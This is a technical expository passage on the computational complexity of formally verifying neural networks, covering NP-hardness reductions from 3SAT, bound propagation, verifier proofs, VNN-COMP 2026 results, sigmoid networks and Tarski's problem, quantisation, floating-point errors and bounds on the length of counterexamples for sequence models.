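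The network has one input per Boolean variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. If x stands for a variable, 1 − x stands for its negation. A clause with literals a, b and c becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c),

which is 0 if all three literals are 0 and 1 if at least one of them is 1. The network adds up the values of the m clauses, and φ_out requires the total to be m. For inputs of 0 and 1, the network reaches this total exactly when the assignment satisfies the formula.

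But the inputs can be any real numbers. If every input is 1/2, every literal is also 1/2, and the three literals in a clause add up to 3/2. Every clause then has the value 1, so even an unsatisfiable formula appears to have a solution. No condition φ_in can prevent this without also excluding 0 or 1, because linear inequalities that allow both 0 and 1 allow everything in between.

Katz and colleagues tried to exclude the values in between with an extra part of the network, or gadget, which computes ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1) for a small ε. They claimed that for x between 0 and 1, the result lies between 0 and ε only if x is within ε of 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange showed that for any ε up to 1/2, every x between 0 and 1 passes this test. With ε = 0.1 and x = 0.5, for example, both ReLUs are off and the result is 0. Their replacement is

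ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2.

The two ReLUs add up to the distance between x and 1/2, so the whole expression is zero only when x is 0 or 1. Requiring it to be zero for every input completes the reduction. Katz and colleagues repaired their gadget differently in an extended version of their paper, but that version still lacked the bound on the size of the input.

Sälzer and Lange also proved that networks with one hidden layer and one output are enough for NP-hardness. For a formula with n variables and m clauses, the network takes n inputs restricted to values between 0 and 1. It adds up their distances from 1/2 and subtracts ReLU(1 − a − b − c) for each clause, where a, b and c are the values of the clause's literals. The sum of the distances is at most n/2, and reaches n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1. In that case each unsatisfied clause subtracts 1, so the output is n/2 exactly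 when the inputs encode a satisfying assignment. This network has 2n + m ReLUs.

The problem remains NP-hard even if every weight and bias is −c, 0 or d, for any fixed positive rational numbers c and d. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, show that it also stays NP-complete for networks that compute with a limited number of bits. Wurm cites a result by Soltanalian which suggests that the hardness does not depend on finely tuned weights. Even with random noise on every weight and bias, no sound and complete verifier runs in expected polynomial time, unless randomised algorithms can solve all problems in NP efficiently.

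Developers also use the reduction to test verifiers. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe one such benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. It encodes 100 random 3SAT formulas, half of them satisfiable, as ReLU networks with one hidden layer. The designers know the right answer for every formula, so they can catch a verifier that gives a wrong one.

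### Ruling out many patterns at once

The difficulty of finding a counterexample depends mainly on the number of ReLUs. With k ReLUs, the search requires at most 2ᵏ linear programs, or 1,024 for ten ReLUs. Sälzer and Lange note that this takes polynomial time for any fixed k, however many inputs and linear neurons the network has.

Verifiers can handle larger networks when the property fixes the state of many ReLUs. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) describes the standard methods for finding these ReLUs. The simplest starts from the allowed range of each input and calculates a range for every neuron, layer by layer. If the value going into a ReLU is never negative, the ReLU is always on, and if it is never positive, the ReLU is always off. Such neurons are called stable, and a verifier doesn't need to guess their state.

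In the example, x₁ − x₂ ranges from −1 to 1 and 3x₁ − 1 ranges from −1 to 2, so both neurons are unstable. If the property covered only inputs with x₁ ≥ 1/2, then 3x₁ − 1 would be at least 1/2, so h₂ would always be on and two patterns would remain instead of four.

For unstable neurons, a method called CROWN replaces the ReLU with linear upper and lower bounds. If z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then ReLU(z) lies on or below the straight line that joins its values at l and u. It also lies on or above the line αz for any α from 0 to 1. Suppose we want to prove that the example network's output stays below 1/2, which is true. The bounds give

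N(x₁, x₂) ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 − α(3x₁ − 1).

With α = 1/6, the terms in x₁ cancel and the right-hand side is 2/3 − x₂/2, which is at most 2/3. This single calculation covers all four patterns. It would prove that the output stays below 0.7, but it is too loose to prove a bound of 1/2.

The verifier can now split on h₁. If h₁ is on, it equals x₁ − x₂ exactly, and choosing α = 1/3 for h₂ gives an upper bound of 1/3 − x₂. If h₁ is off, the output is −h₂, which is at most 0. Both bounds are below 1/2, so the proof needs two cases instead of four linear programs. Combining bounding and splitting in this way is called branch and bound. A refinement called α-CROWN adjusts the values of α by gradient descent to tighten the bounds. In the worst case, the verifier still has to split on every unstable neuron.

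### Short refutations and long proofs

A verifier can prove a violation with a single input, but proofs that a property holds may have to be much longer. Unless NP = coNP, whatever proof format we choose, some true properties of ReLU networks have no polynomial-length proof that can be checked in polynomial time. If every true property had such a proof, reachability would be in coNP, and because reachability is NP-complete, NP would equal coNP. Most researchers believe that the two classes differ.

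This matters more because we can't simply trust verifiers, which are complex programs with bugs and rounding errors. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. One of the benchmarks, SoundnessBench, contains counterexamples that its designers hid from standard search methods to catch tools that wrongly report a proof. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring proofs from the tools as a longer-term goal.

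Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, work with a verifier called Marabou that already produces proofs. Each proof is a tree that records how the verifier split the problem into cases. At the end of every branch is a linear program with no solution, along with a list of multipliers that proves this. In the example, with h₁ on and h₂ off, an output of at least 1/2 would require

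x₁ − x₂ ≥ 1/2, 3x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≥ 0.

Multiplying the second inequality by 1/3 gives x₁ ≤ 1/3. Together with x₂ ≥ 0, this implies x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1/3, which contradicts the first inequality. The multipliers 1, 1/3 and 1 are the proof for this branch, and a checker can confirm it using only multiplication and addition. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist for every linear program with no solution.

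Marabou's proofs also contain lemmas, which are tighter neuron bounds that the verifier deduced during verification. Each lemma has its own list of multipliers, and Isac and colleagues measure proof size by counting the lists for both branches and lemmas. They found that many lemmas are not used in the final contradictions. Their method works backwards from the end of each branch, marks the lemmas that the contradiction depends on, and deletes the rest.

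A second step removes lemmas that a proof uses but does not need. The contradiction above has slack, since x₁ − x₂ would have to be at least 1/2 but is at most 1/3. If a lemma had only lowered the upper limit on x₁ from 0.4 to 1/3, the contradiction would still hold without it. The table gives averages before and after both steps, for properties that every version of the tool could prove.

| Benchmark | Lists before | Lists after | Checking time before | Checking time after |
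|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 302,021 | 52,890 | 66.4 s | 7.8 s |
| cersyve (safety of controllers) | 163,592 | 51,284 | 13.8 s | 2.6 s |
| CORA (digit recognition) | 49,202 | 8,820 | 1,633 s | 266 s |
| MaxLeaky (other activations) | 55,343 | 34,853 | 2.7 s | 1.9 s |
| Robot navigation | 25,550 | 8,017 | 0.32 s | 0.11 s |
| SafeNLP (sentence classification) | 55,067 | 10,119 | 5.9 s | 1.0 s |

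Even the original ACAS Xu proofs are tiny compared with a list of 2³⁰⁰ patterns, so branch and bound avoids nearly all of the worst-case search on these networks. The proofs are still much longer than a counterexample, which consists of five numbers. The averages also leave out the hardest properties. Without the new method, Marabou ran out of its 16 gigabytes of memory on 57 of 180 ACAS Xu queries. With only the first step, which deletes unused lemmas, it never ran out of memory and proved 107 properties instead of 82, although 29 queries reached the five-hour time limit. Adding the second step made the average proof smaller, but Marabou ran out of memory on 11 queries.

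### What verifiers could handle in 2026

Eleven teams entered VNN-COMP 2026, up from the eight that Kaulen and colleagues reported for 2025. The main track had 3,373 queries. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code. The organisers attribute the best results to linear bounds and branch-and-bound search running on graphics processors.

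The 94% is not an estimate for arbitrary networks, because the people who propose a benchmark choose its networks, properties and time limits. Some remove queries that are too easy, and others include queries they know to be hard. The individual benchmarks are more informative. The table shows the best result by any single tool.

| Benchmark | Networks | Inputs | Proved | Violated | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
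| ACAS Xu | 300 ReLUs | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| cGAN (image generation) | 0.5 to 68 million parameters | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| CORA (image classification) | 1,750 ReLUs | 784 or 3,072 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| CIFAR-100 (image classification) | 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |

Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu queries with a limit of 116 seconds per query. When researchers first worked on these queries, some took days and others never finished. The CIFAR-100 networks have 19 or 21 layers with weights, and the limit was 100 seconds. The designers had already removed the queries that CROWN could prove without splitting.

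The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The cGAN networks have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, which the properties restrict to small ranges. The tools left one of 21 cGAN queries unsolved, compared with 28 of 180 for the much smaller CORA networks. The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, but some of its queries allow only a single pixel to change. Another benchmark, Relusplitter, rewrites a network to compute the same function with more unstable ReLUs, which makes the same property harder to verify.

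The ViT benchmark tests the robustness of two vision transformers that classify images. Their designers shrank them to two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters each to make verification feasible.

Training can make a network easier to verify, but some queries remain unsolved. The designer of one 2026 benchmark trained six image classifiers so that verifiers could prove their robustness. He then ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 queries, with up to 1,000 seconds for each. It failed to finish 2,994 of them, about 5% overall and 14% for the worst network. The competition used 60 of the queries, favoring slow and unfinished ones, and the best tool solved 38.

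## Smooth activations, tolerances and rounding

The size bound for ReLU networks depends on the constraints being linear once we fix which neurons are on. With a curved activation function, the constraints stay nonlinear, so the only counterexample may be an irrational number.

### Squaring and irrational counterexamples

Suppose a network has one input x between 0 and 2 and one neuron that computes y = x². The property is that the output is never exactly 2, so a violation means y ≥ 2 and y ≤ 2, which are both linear conditions. The only counterexample is x = √2, which is irrational, so a search through all fractions in order of size would run forever without finding it.

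Even when a counterexample is a fraction, it can be too long to write down. Suppose a network has two inputs, x and z, with x fixed at 1/2. It squares x repeatedly, once in each of k layers, and subtracts z from the result. (Squaring neurons can pass z along unchanged, because z = ((z + 1)² − z² − 1)/2.) If the property is that the output is never 0, the only counterexample has z = (1/2)^(2ᵏ). The denominator of z has 1,025 bits with 10 layers and more than a trillion with 40.

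Verification of these networks is still decidable, because an algorithm can show that a solution exists without writing it down. For example, x² + bx + c = 0 has a real solution exactly when b² − 4c ≥ 0, a condition that does not involve x. Tarski proved that variables bound by "for all" or "there exists" can always be eliminated in this way from statements about real numbers that use addition, multiplication and comparisons. Berarducci and Gallinaro (2026) recall in *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field* that this gives an algorithm for deciding whether any such statement is true.

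Verification needs only statements that there exist real numbers satisfying given polynomial equations and inequalities. These statements make up the existential theory of the reals, and the complexity class ∃ℝ is named after this theory. Like verification with uncertain weights, verification of squaring networks is in ∃ℝ, because each neuron contributes a polynomial equation, v = z².

They are also among the hardest problems in the class. Wurm lists a complete problem for ∃ℝ in which every variable lies between 1/2 and 2 and every constraint has the form a + b = c or ab = 1. To translate it into verification, make the variables the network's inputs and put the sums into the input condition. For the products, one hidden layer of squaring neurons is enough, since

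ab = ((a + b)² − a² − b²)/2.

The output condition then requires each product to be 1. ∃ℝ contains NP and lies inside PSPACE, and most researchers expect it to be larger than NP.

Counterexamples can be written finitely again if their coordinates are described as roots of polynomials. For example, "the root of x² = 2 between 1 and 2" describes √2 exactly. Roots of polynomials with integer coefficients are called algebraic numbers, and computers can calculate exactly with such descriptions of them. If polynomial constraints with rational coefficients have a solution, they have an algebraic one. So if a counterexample's size is the length of its description, the procedure that turns a decision algorithm into a size bound works again.

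### Sigmoid networks and Tarski's problem

The sigmoid function σ(x) = eˣ/(eˣ + 1) rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and tanh is a rescaled version of it, tanh(x) = 2σ(2x) − 1. Suppose a network computes σ(x) and the property to verify is that the output is never exactly 2/3. The only counterexample is x = ln 2, which is not an algebraic number, so it cannot be written exactly as a fraction or as a root of a nonzero polynomial with integer coefficients.

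Checking a candidate counterexample is also harder. A computer can calculate a sigmoid network's output to as many digits as we like, so it will eventually detect any difference from the threshold. But if the two are equal, this calculation can never confirm it, because no finite number of matching digits rules out a later difference.

Tarski asked whether his result would still hold if the statements could also use the exponential function. In their 2023 paper, Isac and colleagues proved that this question is equivalent to asking whether verification is decidable for networks that may combine ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU, a less common activation defined as NLReLU(x) = ln(ReLU(x) + 1).

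One direction of the proof translates the verification query into a statement of the kind Tarski asked about. It replaces each equation y = σ(x) with (eˣ + 1)·y = eˣ and treats the other activations similarly. An algorithm for Tarski's problem would therefore also verify networks.

The other direction has to express multiplication and the exponential function through activations, because a network's linear layers can only add values and multiply them by constants. Isac and colleagues start with the logarithm. For x ≥ 1, ln x equals NLReLU(x − 1). For x between 0 and 1, they use

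ln x = σ⁻¹(x) − 2·tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x).

At x = 1/2, the three terms are 0, −1.099 and 0.405, which sum to ln(1/2) ≈ −0.693. A network cannot compute the inverse functions directly, but a verification query can include variables a and b with the constraints σ(a) = x and tanh(b) = x. Logarithms then turn multiplication into addition, since for positive numbers r = pq exactly when ln r = ln p + ln q. Negative numbers and zero need separate cases.

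A verification query only asks whether something exists, but Tarski's statements can mix "there exists" with "for all". Wilkie had proved that every formula with the exponential function has an equivalent that uses only "there exists", but Isac and colleagues knew of no algorithm for finding it, so they used the function exp(1/(1 + x²)) instead. Macintyre and Wilkie had shown that such an algorithm exists for this function, and that deciding statements about it would solve Tarski's problem.

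This direction needs NLReLU, so the theorem does not show that verifying networks with only sigmoid and tanh is as hard as Tarski's problem. Verifying them is decidable if his problem has a positive answer, and might still be decidable if it has a negative one. Isac and colleagues also report an earlier result that verification is decidable for sigmoid networks with a single hidden layer.

Tarski's problem, whether the reals with the exponential function are decidable, was still open in September 2026, when *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (2026) listed decidability as a conjecture. Macintyre and Wilkie proved in 1996 that they are decidable if Schanuel's conjecture is true. For real numbers, Schanuel's conjecture is that whenever n numbers have no linear relation with rational coefficients, some n among those numbers and their exponentials have no polynomial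 relation with rational coefficients. The case n = 1 is a known theorem, which implies that ln 2 is not algebraic. Berarducci and Gallinaro gave a new proof of decidability in June 2026, but it also assumes Schanuel's conjecture. They note that decidability is equivalent to a weaker form of the conjecture.

Wilkie's work gives some reason to expect a positive answer. It implies that any set of real numbers defined by a formula with the exponential function is a finite collection of points and intervals. Such a formula cannot define the set of whole numbers, and defining that set is a common way to prove undecidability. The sine function, however, crosses zero infinitely often, and Isac and colleagues cite a proof that adding sine and the constants π and log 2 to the exponential function makes the theory undecidable.

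### Searching a grid

In practice, verification rarely requires deciding whether an output can exactly equal a threshold. If we only look for violations by at least some margin, checking a finite grid of inputs is enough.

Let g(x) be a function of the network's output such that g(x) ≥ 0 exactly when x violates the property. If the violation is y ≥ 0.5, then g(x) = N(x) − 0.5. For a digit classifier that should answer "3", g(x) is the highest score of any other digit minus the score of 3.

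Suppose that g changes at rate at most L in the maximum norm. This means that if no coordinate of the input changes by more than r, then g changes by no more than L·r. Suppose also that some counterexample x* violates the property by a margin d, so g(x*) ≥ d. For any x whose coordinates all lie within d/L of those of x*,

g(x) ≥ g(x*) − L·(d/L) ≥ d − d = 0.

Every such x is therefore a counterexample. These points fill the part of the cube with side length 2d/L centred on x* that lies within the allowed input range. If we divide the range into cells of width 2d/L and test the centre of each, we will find a counterexample, because the centre of the cell that contains x* is within d/L of x* in every coordinate.

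In the ReLU network from the first section, x lies between 0 and 2, the output peaks at 1, and an output of at least 0.5 violates the property. L = 1, and the peak violates the property by d = 0.5. The cells have width 1 and centres 0.5 and 1.5. Both centres give an output of exactly 0.5, so either one is a counterexample.

With L = 10 and d = 0.1, the cells have width 0.02, so an input between 0 and 1 needs 50 values (0.01, 0.03 and so on up to 0.99). Two inputs need 50² = 2,500 points. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs and needs 50⁷⁸⁴ points, or about 10¹³³². Each candidate is still short, because six bits are enough to choose one of 50 values and a whole image takes 4,704 bits, or 588 bytes.

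A simple upper bound on L, the fastest rate at which the output can change, is the product of one factor per layer. Each factor is the largest sum of absolute incoming weights for any neuron in the layer, times the steepest slope of the activation function, which is 1 for ReLU and tanh and 1/4 for the sigmoid. Three tanh layers whose largest sums are 10 give L = 1,000, which raises the grid for two inputs from 2,500 points to 25 million. The true rate is often lower, because the worst cases in different layers need not occur together.

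If g is at least 0 at some grid point, the property fails. If g is below −d at every grid point, the property holds everywhere, because g cannot rise by more than d between a grid point and the edge of its cell. Otherwise, the grid search shows only that no input violates the property by d or more, and a smaller violation may lie between the grid points. A finer grid can then determine whether the property holds, unless the largest value of g is exactly 0, as in the squaring example with g(x) = −|x² − 2|.

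### What a tolerance gives up

Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, define verification with a tolerance δ. The answer must be "yes, there is a violation" if some allowed input gives an output within distance δ of the forbidden region, and "no" if every output is more than 2δ away. This is called a promise problem because either answer is acceptable in the remaining cases.

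For example, let the forbidden region be y ≥ 0.5 and let δ = 0.01.

| Largest output of the network | Does the property hold? | Answer with the tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | No | Yes, violation |
| 0.495 | Yes | Yes, violation |
| 0.485 | Yes | Either |
| 0.475 | Yes | No violation |

With the tolerance, a reported violation is therefore no longer guaranteed to be real. A "yes" shows only that some output comes within 2δ of the forbidden region, so the network may still be safe. A "no" still proves that the network is safe, and it is slightly stronger than a "no" to the exact problem because it rules out every output within δ of the region. By contrast, the grid search above reports only real violations but can miss those smaller than d. Testing for g ≥ −d instead of g ≥ 0 on the same grid catches every violation but can raise false alarms.

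Bournez and colleagues prove that verification with a tolerance is NP-complete for networks of width 6, where no hidden layer has more than six neurons. The theorem covers tanh, sigmoid, GELU, Swish, ELU, softplus, arctan and the Gaussian. More generally, it covers any continuous activation that is not a polynomial (which excludes squaring) and has a continuous, nonzero slope somewhere, provided that an algorithm can compute its values, and bounds on its slope, in polynomial time. Isac and colleagues had already cited a proof that reachability with an error tolerance is NP-complete for activations with a bounded slope, so the new part is the small width.

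The problem is in NP for these activations by the grid argument. If some output lies within δ of the forbidden region, a fine enough grid contains an input whose output lies within 1.5δ. An algorithm can guess this grid point and calculate its output to within δ/4. That is accurate enough to distinguish a distance of 1.5δ from one of 2δ, so the algorithm never has to test whether two numbers are exactly equal. L can grow exponentially with the number of layers, but the number of bits in a grid point grows only with the logarithm of L.

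The hardness proof starts with ReLU networks of width 4, for which Bournez and colleagues prove that exact verification is NP-complete. Such a network can have as few as four inputs, so it packs a string of bits into a single number. In base 4, this number has the digit 1 for each 0 bit and the digit 3 for each 1 bit. For example, the string 101 becomes 0.313 in base 4, which is 55/64. Numbers that start with 1 lie between 1/4 and 1/2, and those that start with 3 lie between 3/4 and 1, so a few ReLUs can tell them apart. The network then multiplies the number by 4 and subtracts the digit it just read, which brings the next digit to the front.

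Most real inputs do not encode any string, just as most inputs in the 3SAT proof were neither 0 nor 1. The fourth coordinate therefore carries an error signal, which stays at zero only if every digit read so far is valid. The network can thus carry out any polynomial-time computation on the string, such as checking whether it satisfies a 3SAT formula. The hardness result extends to the other activations with two more neurons per layer.

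The grid can therefore be large even with only a few inputs. The network multiplies small differences in the input by 4 for each digit it reads, so after 50 digits, L can be about 4⁵⁰, or 10³⁰.

### Fixed precision

A network on a real chip computes with a fixed number of bits, so it has finitely many inputs. With b bits per input and m inputs, every counterexample has b·m bits, and no proof about linear programs is needed to show this. For an image with 784 pixels of 8 bits each, the bound is 6,272 bits, but there are 2⁶²⁷² possible images, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸. (Sequence models differ in that their inputs can have any length even at fixed precision.)

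Networks whose weights are stored in such a format are called quantised networks, and verifying them is still NP-complete. To show that the problem is in NP, Alsmann and colleagues guess an input and run the network on it, without using the activation-pattern proof. They prove NP-hardness by reusing the encoding of 3SAT. Its weights have absolute value 0, 1/2 or 1, and the sums it computes are no larger than the number of clauses, so a few bits of precision are enough.

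Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2021) had proved in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* that verifying quantised networks is PSPACE-hard, which seemed to show that quantisation makes the problem harder. The properties they consider are bit-vector formulas, which can combine individual bits of the outputs with "and", "or" and "not". The number of bits per value is part of the input and is written in binary, so 21 digits are enough to specify values 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 bits long.

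The proof uses these long values as truth tables. Take the statement "for every x there is a y such that exactly one of them is true". Write x as the two-bit vector 01, with one position for each case. The vector y = 10 then gives a suitable answer in both positions, and a single bitwise formula can check them together:

(x or y) and not (x and y) = 11.

With 20 "for all" variables, the vectors need 2²⁰ positions, but the formula that checks them does not get longer. Deciding whether statements of this kind are true is PSPACE-complete. In the translation, the network supplies the vectors and the property contains the formula.

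Henzinger and colleagues attribute the extra hardness to the network, because satisfiability of the bit-vector formulas alone is in NP. Alsmann and colleagues attribute it to the richer property language, because with linear properties the problem stays in NP even if the bit width is given as a separate number in binary. In their proof, a linear property always has a solution of polynomial length, so there is no need to guess values with millions of bits. They classify the cases as follows.

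| Network | Linear properties | Bit-vector properties |
|---|---|---|
| Already quantised | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Rounded to a given fixed-point format | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Rounded to a given floating-point format with constant exponent width | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Rounded to any given floating-point format | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |

The first row shows that the property language only partly explains the hardness. Bit-vector properties cause PSPACE-hardness only when the bit width is a separate input that can be exponentially larger than the network's description. If the weights are stored at that width, the input is long enough for the problem to be in NP. The hard cases also have little relevance to current hardware, whose number formats usually have 4 to 64 bits.

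The PSPACE algorithm for fixed-point numbers reads all the values in parallel, one bit position at a time, starting with the lowest. It stores only the carries and a little information about rounding, so its memory use hardly depends on the bit width of the numbers. In floating-point arithmetic, adding two numbers with different exponents requires shifting one of them, possibly by very many places. The algorithm would have to store all the bits in between, and Alsmann and colleagues leave open whether another method can avoid this.

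Quantisation does make verification harder in practice, because in fixed-point arithmetic the graph of a ReLU is a staircase with exponentially many flat steps. Linear programming works well for the two straight pieces of a real-valued ReLU, but Henzinger and colleagues note that it is extremely inefficient for so many steps. They translate the network into bit-vector constraints for an SMT solver instead. They made this up to a thousand times faster than existing tools by fixing values known in advance, using no more bits than each variable needs and removing redundant constraints.

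### When a proof over the reals fails for the program

Most network verifiers model the network in exact real arithmetic, while the deployed program rounds after every operation. With rounding, the order of additions can change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (16,777,216 + 1) + 1 equals 16,777,216, because the format cannot represent 16,777,217 and each sum rounds back down. Adding the two ones first gives 16,777,218.

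*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives a counterexample for a single activation function, SoftSign(x) = x/(1 + |x|). Over the real numbers, SoftSign never decreases as x increases, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286.

The error comes from the denominator. Near 15, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 2⁻²⁰ apart, and the second input is three steps above 15. Adding 1 moves the value past 16, where the gap between neighbours doubles to 2⁻¹⁹. The exact sum is 16 plus one and a half of these larger steps, and the rounding rule raises it to 16 plus two steps. The denominator therefore grows by a third more than the numerator, which makes the quotient fall. A correct proof that the mathematical SoftSign function is monotone therefore does not hold for the program.

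Errors like this can also affect whole networks. Henzinger and colleagues cite Jia and Rinard, who constructed counterexamples for the floating-point version of a network that a verifier had proved robust over the real numbers. Henzinger and colleagues also cite a study that found practical networks in which a property held or failed depending on the precision.

A tolerance can account for rounding error. If the program's output never differs from the exact output by more than δ, a "no" from verification with tolerance δ also holds for the program. But someone has to prove that bound, and the bound depends on the order of operations and on the mathematical library. The C standard leaves the exact results of functions such as the exponential to each library, so the same program can give different outputs on two machines.

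The alternative is to verify the program itself. Manino and colleagues built NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a benchmark of 912 C programs, and tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on it. The programs range from single mathematical functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. Each contains an assertion, which holds in 450 of the programs and fails in 462.

For the mathematical and activation functions, the researchers found the right answers by checking every possible 32-bit input. This applies the trivial size bound directly, and it is feasible because one input has only about 4.3 billion values. In floating-point arithmetic, 16 of 58 expected properties of functions such as the exponential, sine and square root failed, as did 13 of 57 properties of activation functions. The same method worked for small networks with one input, but a network with two unrestricted inputs would need 2⁶⁴ runs,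 or about 18 billion billion.

On average, the verifiers gave the right answer for 11% of the programs, a wrong answer for 3%, and no verdict for the rest, so about one in five of their verdicts was wrong. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. Missing support for the mathematical library might have caused some of the difficulty, but supplying the source code of its functions brought only minor improvements.

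This is far below the success rate of the best tools in VNN-COMP 2026. The benchmarks differ, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but Manino and colleagues cite an earlier study that compared both kinds of tools and also found that software verifiers timed out more often. Most software verifiers improved greatly between 2023 and 2024, after the first version of NeuroCodeBench was released. The second version, released in late 2025, has had a smaller effect so far.

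## Fixed-precision sequence models: bounds that are exponential or worse

Even at fixed precision, a sequence model has infinitely many inputs, so the bounds in this section limit the length of a shortest counterexample. If the number of bits can grow with the length of the input word, even logarithmically, verification is undecidable for several kinds of sequence model, so no computable bound exists for them. With a fixed number of bits, the usual architectures have computable bounds, some exponential in the size of the network and others doubly exponential.

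Most of these results concern satisfiability, which is whether a network accepts at least one word. *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (Alsmann and Lange, 2025) gives the example of checking that a network rejects every word with a suspicious symbol by testing whether it accepts at least one word that contains such a symbol.

### Counting the states of a recurrent network

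A recurrent network reads a word one letter at a time and keeps a state, which is a fixed-length list of numbers. The old state and the next letter determine the new state, and the last state determines whether the network accepts. If the state has D numbers of k bits each, it can take at most 2^(kD) values, so the network is a finite automaton with at most that many states, as Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) point out in *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*.

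Like a shortest run of a finite-state system, a shortest accepted word never reaches the same state twice, so it has at most 2^(kD) − 1 letters. For example, let the state be a 2-bit number that starts at 0. Each a raises it by one until it reaches 3, each b leaves it unchanged, and the network accepts at 3. On the word abbaa, the state goes 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3. Removing the two b's leaves aaa, the shortest accepted word, which has 2² − 1 = 3 letters.

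If an automaton with m states describes the violation, its product with the network has at most m·2^(kD) states, and the bound becomes m·2^(kD) − 1. An automaton that records whether a suspicious symbol has occurred has two states, so it only doubles the number of states. The network's own state matters far more, since a state of 1,000 16-bit numbers has 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible values, or about 10⁴⁸¹⁶.

State-space models are a newer kind of recurrent network and an alternative to transformers. In each layer, the new state is a matrix times the old state, plus a term that depends on the current input. Alsmann and Lange prove that if such a model has L layers, each with a state of d b-bit numbers, and accepts at least one word, then it accepts one of length at most 2^(2Ldb). The states of all the layers together take Ldb bits. The exponent is twice that because a layer's output depends on its input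 as well as its state, so the proof requires both to repeat.

An algorithm can guess such a long word one letter at a time, storing only the current state and a step counter. This takes polynomial memory, so satisfiability is in PSPACE. For models whose matrices are diagonal and may depend on the input, the problem is PSPACE-complete, even with 6-bit numbers. The hardness proof translates any formula of linear temporal logic over finite words into a state-space model, using one or two layers for each part of the formula. Since a short formula can describe an n-bit counter, some models of size polynomial in n accept no word shorter than 2ⁿ.

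### Short counterexamples in trained networks

Trained recurrent networks often fail on much shorter words. In *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2020) trained 30 networks to imitate random automata with up to 30 states and five letters. They checked the networks against 138 specifications. The largest networks in this design have four layers with 600 hidden values each. At 32 bits per value, the hidden values alone allow 2⁷⁶⁸⁰⁰ states.

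The method queries the network on selected words and builds a small automaton that matches its outputs. An ordinary model checker then searches the automaton for a word that violates the property. If it finds one, the method runs that word through the network. If the network's output confirms the violation, the word is a real counterexample. Otherwise, the method uses the word to refine the automaton.

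| Method | Specifications with a violation found | Average length of counterexample | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 122 | 111 | 92 s |
| Learn the automaton first, then check it | 30 | 7 | 444 s |
| Check while learning | 109 | 11 | 21 s |

Checking while learning found a counterexample of length 2 for each of seven further networks trained to recognise chains of contacts between people. These lengths are short partly because the method starts with small automata and so tends to find short violations first. They do not show that the remaining specifications hold or that any violations of them would be short.

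Khmelnitsky and colleagues also used loops in the learned automata to make counterexamples longer, the reverse of the cutting argument. One network wrongly accepted abcee, and the automaton had a loop on abce. Every string formed by repeating abce up to 100 times before the final e was also a counterexample. They found similar loops for 81 of the 109 violations.

If the method finds no violation, it gives only a statistical guarantee. With the settings in the experiments, there is at least a 99.95% chance that fewer than 0.05% of random words violate the specification. Long words are rare in the random sample, so a network could pass and still have a long counterexample. Ruling that out would require searching all words up to the state-counting bound or a different kind of proof, such as an invariant.

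### Cutting words for a transformer encoder

A transformer keeps a vector for every position in the word, so its state has no fixed size. Each layer updates all the vectors using attention. At each position, an attention head gives every position a score, turns the scores into weights, and takes a weighted average of the vectors. Softmax gives every position some weight, larger for higher scores, while hardmax divides the weight equally among the positions with the highest score. The last position can draw on more vectors as the word gets longer, so we cannot simply count states.

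Sälzer and colleagues prove a small-word property for encoders with fixed precision and periodic position encodings. A position encoding is a vector that marks a letter's position in the word, and these encodings repeat every p positions. If such an encoder accepts any word, it accepts one whose length is at most exponential in a polynomial of the encoder's size. The proof works by shortening longer accepted words.

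1. Divide the word into blocks of p letters. Deleting whole blocks does not change the position encodings of the letters that remain.
2. Keep one copy of every different block permanently. This matters for hardmax, because deleting the only letter with the highest score could change the result completely.
3. Go through the blocks between two permanent ones. After each block, record the attention weights and averages that every head would compute from the word so far, for all the vectors that occur in the computation.
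4. With fixed precision, only finitely many records are possible. In a long enough stretch, two records are therefore identical, and the blocks between them can go.
5. Repeat until every stretch is short.

After each cut, the remaining letters have the same vectors as before in every layer, so the encoder still accepts. Suppose, for example, that a head adds 1 for every a in 8-bit arithmetic. If the sum saturates at 255, a's after the 255th make no difference. If it wraps around to 0, it repeats after every 256 a's. In either case, several hundred a's can be removed from a word with 1,000 of them without changing the sum.

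The records in step 3 stay manageable because every position attends to the whole word, so two positions with the same letter and the same place in the period have the same vector in every layer. With s letters and period p, each layer has at most s·p different vectors, however long the word is.

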